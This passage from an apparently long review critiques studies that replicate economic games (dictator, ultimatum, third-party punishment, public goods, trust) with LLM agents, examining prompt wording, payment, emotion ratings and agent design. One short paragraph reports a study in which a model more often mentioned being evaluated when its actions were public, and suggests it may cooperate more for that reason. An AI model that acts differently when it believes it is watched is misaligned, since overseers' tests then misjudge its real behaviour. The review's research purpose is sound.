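These interventions probably did not change altruism. Fan and colleagues trained the probe by labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". But a purely selfish responder accepts every positive offer to get the money, and a purely altruistic one accepts to benefit the proposer. Responders reject offers because they care about equality or want to punish unfairness. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, steering towards generosity made responders demand more, whereas the altruistic persona used by Fan and colleagues had the opposite effect, making them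 accept smaller offers.

Another weakness is that a probe trained on these choices could learn to recognize large offers, because the size of the offer largely determines whether an agent accepts. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction might then make the agent treat a small offer as a larger one. Training the probe on accepted and rejected offers of the same size would help rule this out.

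### How much the wording matters

Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models, giving up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The eight system prompts were an empty one, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four longer ones from the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

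The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The DeepSeek prompt made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's own model. The Grok prompt had a similar effect on Gemini and GPT, while the Claude prompt changed little. Companies wrote these longer prompts for general use. A researcher who tests a model through a chatbot may therefore be measuring the effect of the company's prompt.

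The models differed in how sensitive they were to the other changes. DeepSeek and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split almost regardless of the wording, amount or unit. The amount Gemini gave changed sharply with small differences in wording, and it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Gemini also gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

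Repeating a single prompt cannot reveal this kind of instability. Suppose the average gift varies between neutral wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of σ_r. With k wordings and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_w²/k + σ_r²/(kn)).

If σ_w is 10 percentage points and σ_r is 5, then 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of about 10 points. Ten runs of each of ten wordings reduce it to about 3.2 points with the same number of model calls. Calculating the error only from the variation among the 100 runs of one wording would give half a point, which is about 20 times too small.

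This doesn't undermine every result from a single prompt. Claude would probably still split the money equally if the prompt were reworded, and Zhang and colleagues checked that their generous and selfish personas produced similar patterns with other amounts and synonyms. But a difference of a few percentage points between two models, or between a model and people, means little if the researcher tried only one version of the prompt.

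A replication should normally keep the human instructions as its main version, because the people in the baseline read those words. Neutral rewordings can then show how much the result depends on the wording. Choosing a wording because it fits the human results is riskier. In earlier work on the ultimatum game, Kitadai and colleagues found that agents behaved more like people when the prompt stated what the coins were worth but did not tell the agents to maximize profit. They kept this wording in the trait study, so even their bare agents had instructions chosen partly because they fit human behaviour.

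### Paying people to guess the norm

As the formula for the dictator's choice showed, the amounts dictators give do not reveal what people consider appropriate. In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method for measuring this directly. Participants read about a decision and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among the other participants.

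Because participants earn the bonus by matching the most common rating, one who privately thinks a dictator may keep everything still does best, on average, by giving the rating she thinks is most likely to be the most common. The method therefore measures a shared belief about what people approve of, which is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

Now suppose the guesser is a language model that cannot use the money. With b at zero, every rating earns the same, and the payment no longer gives any reason to report the common view instead of a private one. The prompt can still mention a bonus, and the model may answer as a paid person would, but the experimenter has lost the mechanism that made the answer credible. (The next case, on costly punishment, takes up the wider problem of paying a model.)

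Removing the bonus also leaves it unclear whose answers the model should match. Matching other copies of itself is trivial, because identical agents tend to agree on any answer, including a strange one. If the model has to match people instead, researchers can score its predictions against human ratings. This version is useful and needs no payment, but it tests how well the model predicts human norms, and a model could predict every rating correctly without following those norms when it divides money.

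### Different norms for a machine

Niszczota and Antoniou used the Krupka-Weber method to test whether people apply the same norms to an LLM acting on someone's behalf. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half read about a human dictator, and half read about an LLM after a person had delegated the decision to it. Participants received £0.75 and could earn another £0.50 for matching the most common answer.

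Their regression estimates give these average ratings, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate):

| Amount given | Human dictator | LLM dictator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.17 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.07 |

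People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the human and the LLM. But they rated the LLM lower than the human for every gift from £0 to £7, and a gift of £4 dropped from mildly appropriate to slightly inappropriate. The rating for an equal split was also 0.20 lower. Since an equal split isn't stingy, some of the drop probably reflects disapproval of letting a machine decide.

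The wording of the instructions may also explain why nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the dictator was an LLM. People read that a participant had delegated the task to the LLM, but also that the LLM would receive the £10 and keep whatever it did not give away. Some may have pictured a machine keeping money it had no use for rather than an assistant protecting its user's share. People were also asked to answer truthfully from their own opinions but were paid for matching the majority, so the ratings may mix personal views with guesses about others.

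The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They judged rejections by an LLM responder about the same as rejections by a person, so they did not seem to object to a machine enforcing fairness. When the LLM was the proposer, they found it no more appropriate to reject its low offers than a person's, but more appropriate to reject its offers above half, by 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike an LLM being too generous with the money of the person it represents.

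Ratings and behaviour do not always agree. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a human, and less likely to reject high ones. In the ratings, low offers showed no such difference, and high offers were rated less favourably when they came from an AI. Participants in the 2025 experiment played repeatedly, while the raters judged a single decision, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

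An agent study can therefore compare a model with more than one human benchmark. A model that gives away £4 out of £10 gives more than the average person, who would give about £2.80. Its choice is mildly appropriate by the norm for human dictators, but slightly inappropriate by the norm for an LLM acting on someone's behalf.

A researcher who wants agents to stand in for people should compare them with what people do, including the many who give little. A researcher asking how an assistant should divide its user's money has more reason to consult the norms for delegates, though so far these come only from the UK and the US. Calling a model "fairer than humans" because it gives half compares it with what people do, even though people also think half is the right amount to give.

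## Paying to punish an unfair split: costs, payment and reported feelings

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may be enforcing a norm or retaliating against someone who shortchanged her. Third-party punishment experiments separate these motives by giving the decision to an observer who has lost nothing. The observer sees one player divide money with another and can give up some of her own money to reduce the divider's. Parts of this experiment are hard to replicate with LLM agents because a model has no money to lose, and because the ratings of anger or satisfaction that researchers often collect along with the choices may influence a model more than they influence a person.

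### An observer with nothing to gain

In *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher gave a dictator 100 points, and he could transfer up to 50 to a recipient who had none. An observer had 50 points, and each point she spent on punishment took three away from the dictator. Points were worth real money. Everyone was anonymous and played once, so punishing could not make an observer look trustworthy to future partners, and a selfish observer had no reason to do it.

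Almost two-thirds of the observers punished dictators who gave less than half, and they punished more as the gift got smaller. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which cost him 42. Each 10 points that a dictator held back cost him about 8.4 points in punishment, so he still gained slightly by keeping more. In a companion experiment, recipients who could punish their own dictator spent roughly twice as much as observers did. Punishment by observers is still better evidence of a norm, because they are not retaliating for a loss of their own.

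The instructions offered observers "deduction points" and never used the words "punish" or "sanction", so the wording did not suggest that anyone deserved punishment. Observers also stated in advance how they would respond to every possible transfer. This produces more data, but it may dampen the anger people feel when they see an actual unfair split. In a questionnaire about imagined situations, people's reported emotions fitted the pattern of punishment. Fehr and Fischbacher took this as consistent with emotions driving the decisions, but not as proof.

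### What payment does, and what a number in a prompt does

Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out induced value theory, the standard reason for paying participants. An experimenter cannot see how much a participant cares about a point in a game, but she can promise to exchange points for cash at a fixed rate. If she assumes only that people choose the higher-paying of two otherwise identical options, then the points have the value she gave them, whatever the participant thinks of the game.

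For third-party punishment, this turns a choice into a measurement. Let v be the amount of money that punishing the divider is worth to the observer, c the cost in points and r the exchange rate. She punishes if

v > r × c.

Suppose a point is worth 0.01 yuan. An observer who punishes at a cost of 6 points but not at 7 has shown that punishing is worth between 0.06 and 0.07 yuan to her.

For an agent, r is effectively zero, so its choices do not reveal v. The stated cost is still useful because it indicates which option a person would find expensive, and a model trained on many texts about prices and sacrifices may punish less as the cost rises. A researcher who finds this pattern has measured how a number in the prompt changes the answer, not what the agent would sacrifice.

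In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether promising money affects how well models perform. They gave 23 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no pay. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without promised pay. Belotti and colleagues suggest using this lack of response to pay to detect bots, since people usually respond to incentives.

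This result shows that a promised bonus does not make models more accurate, but they may still consider money when deciding how to treat others. The bonus was separate from the addition problem, whereas the cost of punishing is part of the agent's decision.

Other experiments vary the size of the stakes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenters multiply every payoff by a constant λ. The ranking of the outcomes stays the same, so a purely self-interested player has no reason to change strategy. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examines the same scaling in several languages.

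With human participants, an experimenter can change the size of the numbers without changing the stake by adjusting the exchange rate. Ninety points at 0.001 yuan each are worth the same as nine points at 0.01 yuan. An agent whose payoff is only stated has no real stake, so changing the numbers or the exchange rate changes only the text it reads. If its behaviour changes when λ rises, it may be drawing on an idea of what people do when more is at stake, or simply reacting to larger numerals. Stating the same sum in different units would help distinguish the two explanations. To create real stakes, the experiment would need to affect the agent's later work, such as by changing its budget for further model calls, or impose a cost on someone else, such as the user whose money the agent is spending.

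### From screens to prompts

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of third-party punishment by agents. It comes from a different team than HumanStudyProgram. The study covers 1,159 adults and 4,068 agents, who made 796,100 decisions in total, about 64,000 of them by people. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering.

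In the first experiment, 1,017 people each saw 60 rounds. In every round, two new players had earned 30 points together, and Player 1 decided how to split them. The split was either equal or favoured Player 1, from 16:14 to 20:10. The participant had 10 points and could keep them all by accepting the split, or pay that round's cost, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2 kept the same amount either way. The 60 rounds covered every combination of the six splits and ten costs, in random order.

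| Step | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fills in five questionnaires about traits | Receives one participant's age, gender and five trait scores as a persona |
| Rules | Reads instructions | Receives the rules in a system prompt |
| Split | Sees it on a screen | Reads it in a game prompt |
| First feeling | Clicks a point on a grid | Writes two numbers |
| Decision | Sees the cost, then punishes or accepts | Reads the cost, then answers "punish" or "accept" |
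| Second feeling | Clicks on the grid again | Writes two more numbers |
| Payment | 0.01 yuan per point | Points stated in the prompt |

The grid and the numbers both recorded valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how intense it was), each on a scale from −100 to 100. The traits included sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity and concern for other people's payoffs.

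Each person therefore had four agent counterparts, one for each model. Unlike in the trait study by Kitadai and colleagues, the same people supplied both the traits and the game results, so it is possible to check whether an agent punishes when the person whose traits it was given does. Liu and colleagues mainly compare whole groups instead, and report that agents with personas resembled people more closely than agents without personas did.

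The two versions match closely, partly because the human version was already artificial. A computer simulated Players 1 and 2 for everyone, so a person who punished took nothing from another participant. The stakes were also tiny, since someone who punished all 50 unequal splits would have given up 225 of her 600 points, or 2.25 yuan (about 30 US cents). Still, people had a small but real reason to avoid expensive punishment, which the agents did not have.

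### A slope for people and a step for models

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost rose. Converted into points, the published coefficients imply that, in the middle of the range, each point Player 1 took from Player 2 raised the odds of punishment by about 80%, and each extra point of cost lowered them by about 25%. One more point taken therefore offset roughly two points of cost, so a typical person was about as likely to pay 5 points to punish an 18:12 split as to pay 3 points to punish a 17:13 split.

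The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. Punishment jumped between the equal split and 16:14, then stayed high and nearly level up to 20:10. Three of the models punished less as the cost rose, as people did, but the effect was weaker. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose, possibly because it treated a higher cost as a sign of a more serious offence.

Overall, the agents punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Where a person would punish half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%.

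Some of the flatness could be a ceiling effect. A model that already punishes nearly every 16:14 split can hardly punish a 20:10 split more often, so its choices cannot show whether it considers the second split worse. Costs above 9 points, or punishments that removed only part of Player 1's earnings, might reveal a difference. The splits were also only mildly unfair, since Player 2 always received at least a third of the points, whereas a dictator in the original experiment could give nothing.

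The payoffs do show that the agents were not trying to equalize the two players' earnings. If Player 1 keeps 15 + a points and Player 2 gets 15 − a, the gap between them is 2a. Punishment leaves Player 1 with nothing, so the gap becomes 15 − a. That is smaller than 2a only if a is greater than 5, and a never exceeded 5 in this experiment. Agents that nearly always punished splits such as 16:14 were therefore widening the gap, in that case from 2 points to 14.

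Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to the weight each gives to emotion. After unfair splits, the models' valence ratings were more negative than people's, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 48 points for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5's ratings were also much more negative than people's after equal splits, which suggests that its ratings had little to do with fairness. Among unfair splits, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.19 for people, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini.

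They then trained separate classifiers for people and for each model to predict punishment from unfairness, cost, valence and arousal. A method called SHAP divided the credit for each prediction among these inputs. Cost received 31% of the credit for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. Valence received 21% for people, but 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, where it was the largest contributor.

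The low weight on cost is consistent with the raw choices. The claim that emotion affects the reasoning models' choices more than fairness does is less certain. An agent rates its feelings right after reading the split, so the rating depends heavily on how unfair the split was. Because the two inputs overlap, a classifier may give more weight to valence even if unfairness produced both the rating and the choice.

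A comparison of wording has a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained relatively more emotional terms than people's explanations, which contained more terms about fairness. But the prompt included a request for emotion ratings, so the model had to discuss emotions to complete the task.

### When the question changes the answer

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether asking for emotion ratings affected punishment. They had agents play the same 60 rounds without any mention of feelings and compared their choices with those of agents that gave ratings. They also tested 76 people with and without the ratings. Asking for ratings increased punishment among people and in every model. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini.

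The regression coefficients correspond to the following effects. The last column gives the probability that a participant who would punish half the time without the question punishes when it is included.

| Group | Odds of punishing multiply by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 66% |
| o3-mini | 2.1 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 170 | 99% |

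A language model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. If an agent has just written that its valence is −70, "punish" is a more natural continuation than "accept". A person who rates her feelings by clicking on a grid may also become more aware of her anger, but she does not have to read her rating before she decides. Asking about feelings is therefore part of the treatment for both people and models, and a much stronger part for most of these models.

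This matters for the first experiment, where everyone had to rate their feelings. In that experiment, GPT-3.5's punishment exceeded people's by 3.55 on the log-odds scale, where regression effects add up. In the second, the emotion question raised GPT-3.5's punishment by 4.46 more than it raised people's. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.91, so without the question GPT-3.5 might have punished less than people. The same calculation still gives large positive gaps for DeepSeek-R1 (2.77) and o3-mini (2.41). These figures are rough because they combine two experiments, but they suggest that the finding that models punish more than people is fairly safe for the two reasoning models. For GPT-3.5, it may depend entirely on a question that the researchers added to measure something else.

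In the second experiment, the task differed between people and agents. People made 5 choices without ratings, then 10 with ratings, then 5 without. They judged divisions of 3 yuan in which the recipient got between 0.3 and 0.7 yuan, or 10% to 23%. The agents never saw a recipient get less than a third. The different splits and the shorter session could therefore partly explain why the effect differed in size between people and models.

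People always made their first choices without ratings, so they could also have become more punitive with practice. To test this, another 66 people solved arithmetic problems instead of rating their emotions, and clicked the answers on the same kind of grid. Their punishment did not change significantly when the arithmetic began, so neither practice nor clicking explains the increase well. People who rated their emotions also punished more than those who did arithmetic (p = 0.0004). However, that test has 1,418 degrees of freedom, so it treated 1,420 decisions as independent although only 142 people made them, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The comparison within the 76 people who rated their emotions, which accounts for who made each choice, gave p = 0.013.

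The experiment establishes that producing the rating affects the choice. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the first causal evidence that language models use emotion-like states in moral decisions, and argue that it rules out an association merely inherited from training text. But the result is compatible with such an association. As with the induced sadness and disgust in *Sparks of Rationality*, a model could have learned the link from its training text. It would then punish more after writing down a negative feeling, whether or not it had any comparable internal state before the question. Showing that a state already existed would take evidence from inside the model, such as activations that predict punishment when nobody has mentioned feelings. Liu and colleagues propose looking for such representations.

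Keeping the emotion question out of the agent's memory, as HumanStudyProgram allows, would prevent the question and the ratings from influencing the choices the ratings are supposed to explain, though it would still not show that a rating describes a feeling.

### The same game under another prompt

A second study of the game is part of ProSim, a framework for simulating helpful and cooperative behaviour, and has two versions. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 54 people and a temperature of 1. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 104 people and a temperature of zero. Two members of the ProSim team, Zhen Wu and Yujia Zhou, also worked on *Outraged AI*, so the ProSim study is not fully independent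 of that one.

Agents again judged 60 splits of 30 units, this time in dollars, and could pay to wipe out Player 1's earnings. DeepSeek-V3 punished most often, and cost had little effect on its choices, which agrees with the other study. Llama-3-8B also punished often, largely regardless of how unfair the split was or what punishment cost. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people, though they tended to switch from accepting to punishing at a threshold and punished very unfair splits more often than people did.

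The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen shows that heavy punishment is not a general trait of language models. The setup can also greatly affect how human-like GPT-3.5 appears. In *Outraged AI*, it was the least human-like of the four models on a measure that combined the influence of emotion and cost. In ProSim, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were the most human-like of the five. The studies used different personas, prompts and measures of similarity, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

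The ProSim prompt, which Zhou and colleagues published in full, gives the agents several hints. It states that giving Player 2 exactly $15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other splits are "not absolutely fair". This gives the agents a threshold, so a jump in punishment at the first unequal split is unsurprising. The prompt also calls the agent a "judge" and uses the word "punish" where the original experiment referred to deduction points.

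The prompt's sample answer could also push agents towards punishment. Agents have to rate their emotions, choose, and rate their emotions again in a single reply, and the prompt illustrates this format with an answer in which the choice is 1, the code for punishing. Models often follow examples in a prompt, but Qwen's low punishment rate shows that the sample doesn't always lead them to punish. Giving half of the agents a sample answer that accepts the split would measure its effect.

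ProSim also provides some evidence about promised money, from separate questions about volunteering, donating and other helpful acts. Rewards such as a 100-yuan payment for volunteering made people much more willing to help. Among the models, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became more willing in all six situations, and their willingness rose less than people's did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that money is less salient to language models. These were ratings of willingness and nobody paid out the rewards, so people too were responding to a description of money. The description may have affected people more because they drew on experience of being paid.

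### Do newer models still punish this way?

All the models in these punishment experiments are old by late 2026. The most recent, the version of DeepSeek-R1 in *Outraged AI*, dates from May 2025. Liu and colleagues saw a trend towards more human-like behaviour and compared it to child development, in which children first react rigidly to unfairness and gradually begin to weigh costs. If the trend continued, current models would be more sensitive to the price of punishment than those tested.

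The release dates do not show a simple trend, however. The version of DeepSeek-V3 tested was from March 2025, two months after o3-mini, yet it was much less sensitive to cost. The two reasoning models were more human-like than the other two, so reasoning before answering may matter more than a model's age. This conclusion is tentative because the four models came from only two companies.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a different game, in which group members contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. Members lose money when others contribute less, so they have more reason to punish than an outside observer does. Yet Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B did not pay to punish anyone in any run. This resembles the low punishment rate for Qwen-2.5 in ProSim and is the opposite of what DeepSeek-V3 did.

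*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested the wording in the same kind of game by calling the same costly sanction "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment". Calling it "punishment" did not reduce contributions compared with "deduction", and at some model sizes it produced the highest contributions. The loaded word in the ProSim prompt may therefore matter less than the hint about fairness or the sample answer. But this test measured how much agents contributed when punishment was possible, and the same words could affect an observer's willingness to punish differently.

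## Contributing to a common pool: interaction and the agent's inner design

Most of the experiments so far involve a single decision about how to divide money. In a repeated public goods game, players are tempted each round to keep their money while others contribute, and they adjust to what others did in the previous round. When agents play this game, the results depend heavily on the agent's design, including how much it remembers, what persona it has, and what a program prompts it to consider before each move.

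### Four players and a pool

Each player in a public goods game receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four players who have $20 each and a pool that doubles. If everyone gives $10, the $40 in the pool becomes $80, and each player ends up with $30. If one player gives nothing and the other three still give $10, the $30 in the pool becomes $60, and each player receives $15. The free-rider then has $35, and the other three have $25 each.

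In general, a player's payoff is

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + αC/N,

where e is the money she starts with, cᵢ is her contribution, C is the group's total contribution, α is the multiplier and N is the number of players. In the example, each dollar she contributes brings her back only 50 cents, although the group as a whole receives $2. Someone who cares only about her own money gives nothing, yet all four would have $40 if everyone gave everything.

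People who play once give about half of their money on average. When the game repeats, contributions fall round by round towards zero. One explanation is that many people give only if others do, which resembles the conditional preference in Bicchieri's account of norms. Suppose each player gives 90% of the previous round's average. Contributions that start at 50% then drop to about 19% by the tenth round, even though nobody intends to exploit the group.

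Punishment can stop the decline. In the example, a player who withholds her whole $20 gains $10, because her share of the pool falls by only $10. If each of the other three pays $2 to take $6 from her, she loses $18, which is more than she gained by withholding. But each punisher would be better off leaving the expense to the other two. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people chose in every round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that did not. At first they preferred the group without sanctions, but by the end about 93% chose the group with them.

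In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted this experiment for groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, close to the human figure of 18.3. But they enforced cooperation mainly through rewards, giving about 17 for every punishment, whereas people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. A replication that recorded only contributions would not have shown this difference. DeepSeek-V3, which readily punished unfair splits as an outside observer in *Outraged AI*, gave only one punishment for every 20 rewards here. The observer in that study could not reward anyone, which may explain the contrast.

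### Three human experiments with GPT-4o-mini

Sreedhar and colleagues reran three human experiments on what raises or lowers contributions. Each player was an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with a biography, a memory and a plan. The players went one at a time to a separate room, where they told a moderator agent how much they would give. All the games in the table had one round and a multiplier of 1.6.

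| What varied | People | Agents | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: "Teamwork Game" or "Taxation Game" | 60% or 40% of endowment | Above 60% or below 40% | 10, with two players under each name |
| Contributions visible or hidden | 6 points higher when visible | About 60% or 35% | 5 of each |
| Equal or unequal endowments: players with $20 | About the same | 39% or 35% | 5 equal, 5 or 10 unequal |
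| Players with $50 | About the same | 48% or 42% | 5 equal, same unequal games |
| Players with $80 | Much less when unequal | 63% or 44% | 5 equal, same unequal games |

The paper gives the number of unequal games as ten in one place and five in another. Its p-values fit ten.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the agents replicate the direction of the human effects but often exaggerate their size. The evidence for the direction is strong in the naming experiment, where the two groups of agents differed by far more than chance would produce (t = 7.92), but much weaker in the other two experiments.

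Making contributions visible raised the agents' giving by about 25 percentage points, four times the human effect. The published test result (t = 2.23) implies a standard error of about 11 points. With five games, the gap therefore had to reach roughly 19 points to be significant, and agents that matched the human gap of 6 points would almost certainly have fallen short. Given the same amount of variation, detecting a 6-point effect four times out of five would take more than 100 games per condition.

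Sreedhar and colleagues count the results for players with $20 and $50 as matches because the differences between equal and unequal games were not significant, but a small sample makes a non-significant result likely even when a real difference exists. The agents with $50 gave 6 points less in unequal games, a drop as large as the effect of visibility in humans. The second and third experiments would be better described as pilot studies with results in the same direction as the human ones than as replications.

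The procedure also changed in a way that running more games would not fix. To make contributions visible, Sreedhar and colleagues removed the separate room and had the agents announce their contributions in front of one another. The agents went in order, so later players heard what earlier ones gave before deciding. Some of the agents' larger response may therefore come from copying the first speaker. The human figure comes from a 2017 review of 71 studies of repeated games, in which people could react to one another over several rounds. The four contributions in a game are also not independent, but the published p-value matches a test that treats them as independent.

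Visibility might also make a model more likely to infer that it is being evaluated. In a different cooperation task, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that 19% of GLM 5.3's baseline responses mentioned the possibility of being evaluated, compared with 27% when its actions were public. Such a model might contribute more in public partly because it infers that it is being evaluated.

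Sreedhar and colleagues also ran ten games of five rounds each. Agents who had heard the name "Teamwork" fell from 75% to 55%, while those who had heard "Taxation" rose from 30% to 45%. The team attributes this to the names' effect wearing off, as human studies of another game had found. But each group contained two agents who had heard each name, so the agents may have adjusted to one another. Games in which all four players hear the same name would separate these explanations. The overall average barely changed, from 52.5% to 50%, so the simulation did not reproduce the steady decline that is the best-known human result in this game.

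### Assembling an agent for the trust game

Researchers can examine which parts an agent needs instead of accepting one design. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) does this with Concordia, an open framework for building agents from components. Each component is a question the model answers before a decision. The program then pastes the answers into the prompt for that decision.

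The basic agent ran on GPT-4o and had a memory of past events, a summary of the current situation and an instruction to think step by step. Cross and colleagues added components only when a simpler agent failed to reproduce the human results. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was significant and in the same direction as in people.

They first tried to replicate a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues on whether punishing a selfish person signals that the punisher can be trusted. An observer with no stake in the outcome sees a player keep all of her $10, and can pay $2 to take $6 from her. A newcomer then plays a trust game as the investor, with the observer as the trustee. People sent more to observers who had punished, and those observers did return more.

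| Average share of money | People | Persona only | Persona and theory of mind | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3% | 59.0% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 39.3% |

Without personas, every agent punished, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. Cross and colleagues therefore gave the agents different personas, such as a charity director who believes in karma and a ruthless executive. This was enough to make punishers return more than non-punishers, but newcomers still sent both groups about the same amount. Newcomers began to favour punishers only after the researchers added a "theory of mind" component, which prompted them to consider what kind of person the other player was and how that player might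 respond.

The components come close to supplying the results they are meant to explain. In the trust game, each persona's prompt stated its "cooperation tendency", and the agent saw this statement both when deciding whether to punish and when deciding how much to return, so some consistency between the two decisions was almost guaranteed. The model still had to treat punishment as the cooperative choice, since a kind persona could also have shown mercy. Similarly, the theory-of-mind prompt told agents to consider the other player's past actions, and the main past action in this experiment was punishing or declining to punish. The comparison shows that GPT-4o used this information when prompted to, but it is weaker evidence that people need a separate step of reasoning about other minds to do the same.

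### Gossip, exclusion and a selfish prompt

The second target was a 2014 public goods experiment by Feinberg and colleagues. In groups of four, people received 10 points per round and could contribute to a pool that doubled. They played six rounds under each of three sets of rules and changed partners after every round. The basic version had no additions, while the gossip version let a player send a note about someone to that person's next partners. In the third version, players could also vote to exclude someone from the coming round.

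Cross and colleagues looked for six effects. Three were differences between the versions, with contributions lowest in the basic game, higher with gossip and highest with exclusion. The other three were trends over the six rounds, with people's contributions falling in the basic and gossip versions and rising when they could exclude one another. The table shows average total contributions out of a possible 60 points, with the trend in brackets.

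| Version | People | Persona and theory of mind | Strategy added | Emotion added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 (falling) | 27.4 (no trend) | 12.5 (falling) | 29.1 (rising) |
| Gossip | 29.8 (falling) | 35.5 (rising) | 30.4 (no trend) | 36.8 (rising) |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 (rising) | 36.7 (rising) | 35.8 (rising) | 34.6 (rising) |

The design from the trust game reproduced three of the six effects. Gossip raised contributions, with or without exclusion, and contributions rose over time when exclusion was possible. But contributions did not fall over time in the basic game, and adding exclusion to gossip did not raise them significantly. Adding a strategy component reproduced both of these effects, leaving only the decline in the gossip version missing. A component that prompted agents about their emotions made the results worse, because contributions then rose in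 every version and were lower with exclusion than with gossip alone.

The strategy prompt contained strong hints. It included the instruction "Focus on selfishly maximizing your own earnings" and a question about whether the agents should be "more or less cooperative as the rounds progress". Given these hints, it is not very surprising that contributions fell in a game that rewards free-riding. The more interesting result is that contributions did not fall in the other two versions, even though the agents had the same selfish instruction. The agents apparently took into account that a bad reputation or exclusion would reduce their earnings.

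The claim that agents need personas and theory of mind is also weaker here than in the trust game. Agents needed both to replicate the trust game results, but not to replicate the benefits of gossip. In the published tables, agents with neither component reproduced the same three effects as agents with both, while agents with personas but no theory of mind did worse than either. A search for the smallest sufficient design should therefore have selected the version with neither component at that stage.

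### Fitting a design and predicting a new result

Four optional components allow 16 combinations. Suppose a design has no connection to human behaviour and has a one in three chance of matching each of six effects, since a quantity can go up, go down or stay the same. It would match at least five of them about 2% of the time. With 16 such designs, the chance that at least one does so is about 25%, if their results are independent. Cross and colleagues tried fewer combinations and had reasons for their choices, but they could also change the wording of every prompt.

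The length of an agent's memory can also change the result. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared agents that saw the last two rounds of a public goods game with agents that saw the last 80. With the longer memory, cooperation fell from 47% to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 83% to 46% for Llama-4-Scout, while Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in both cases. A researcher could therefore lower some models' contributions by lengthening the memory, without mentioning selfishness.

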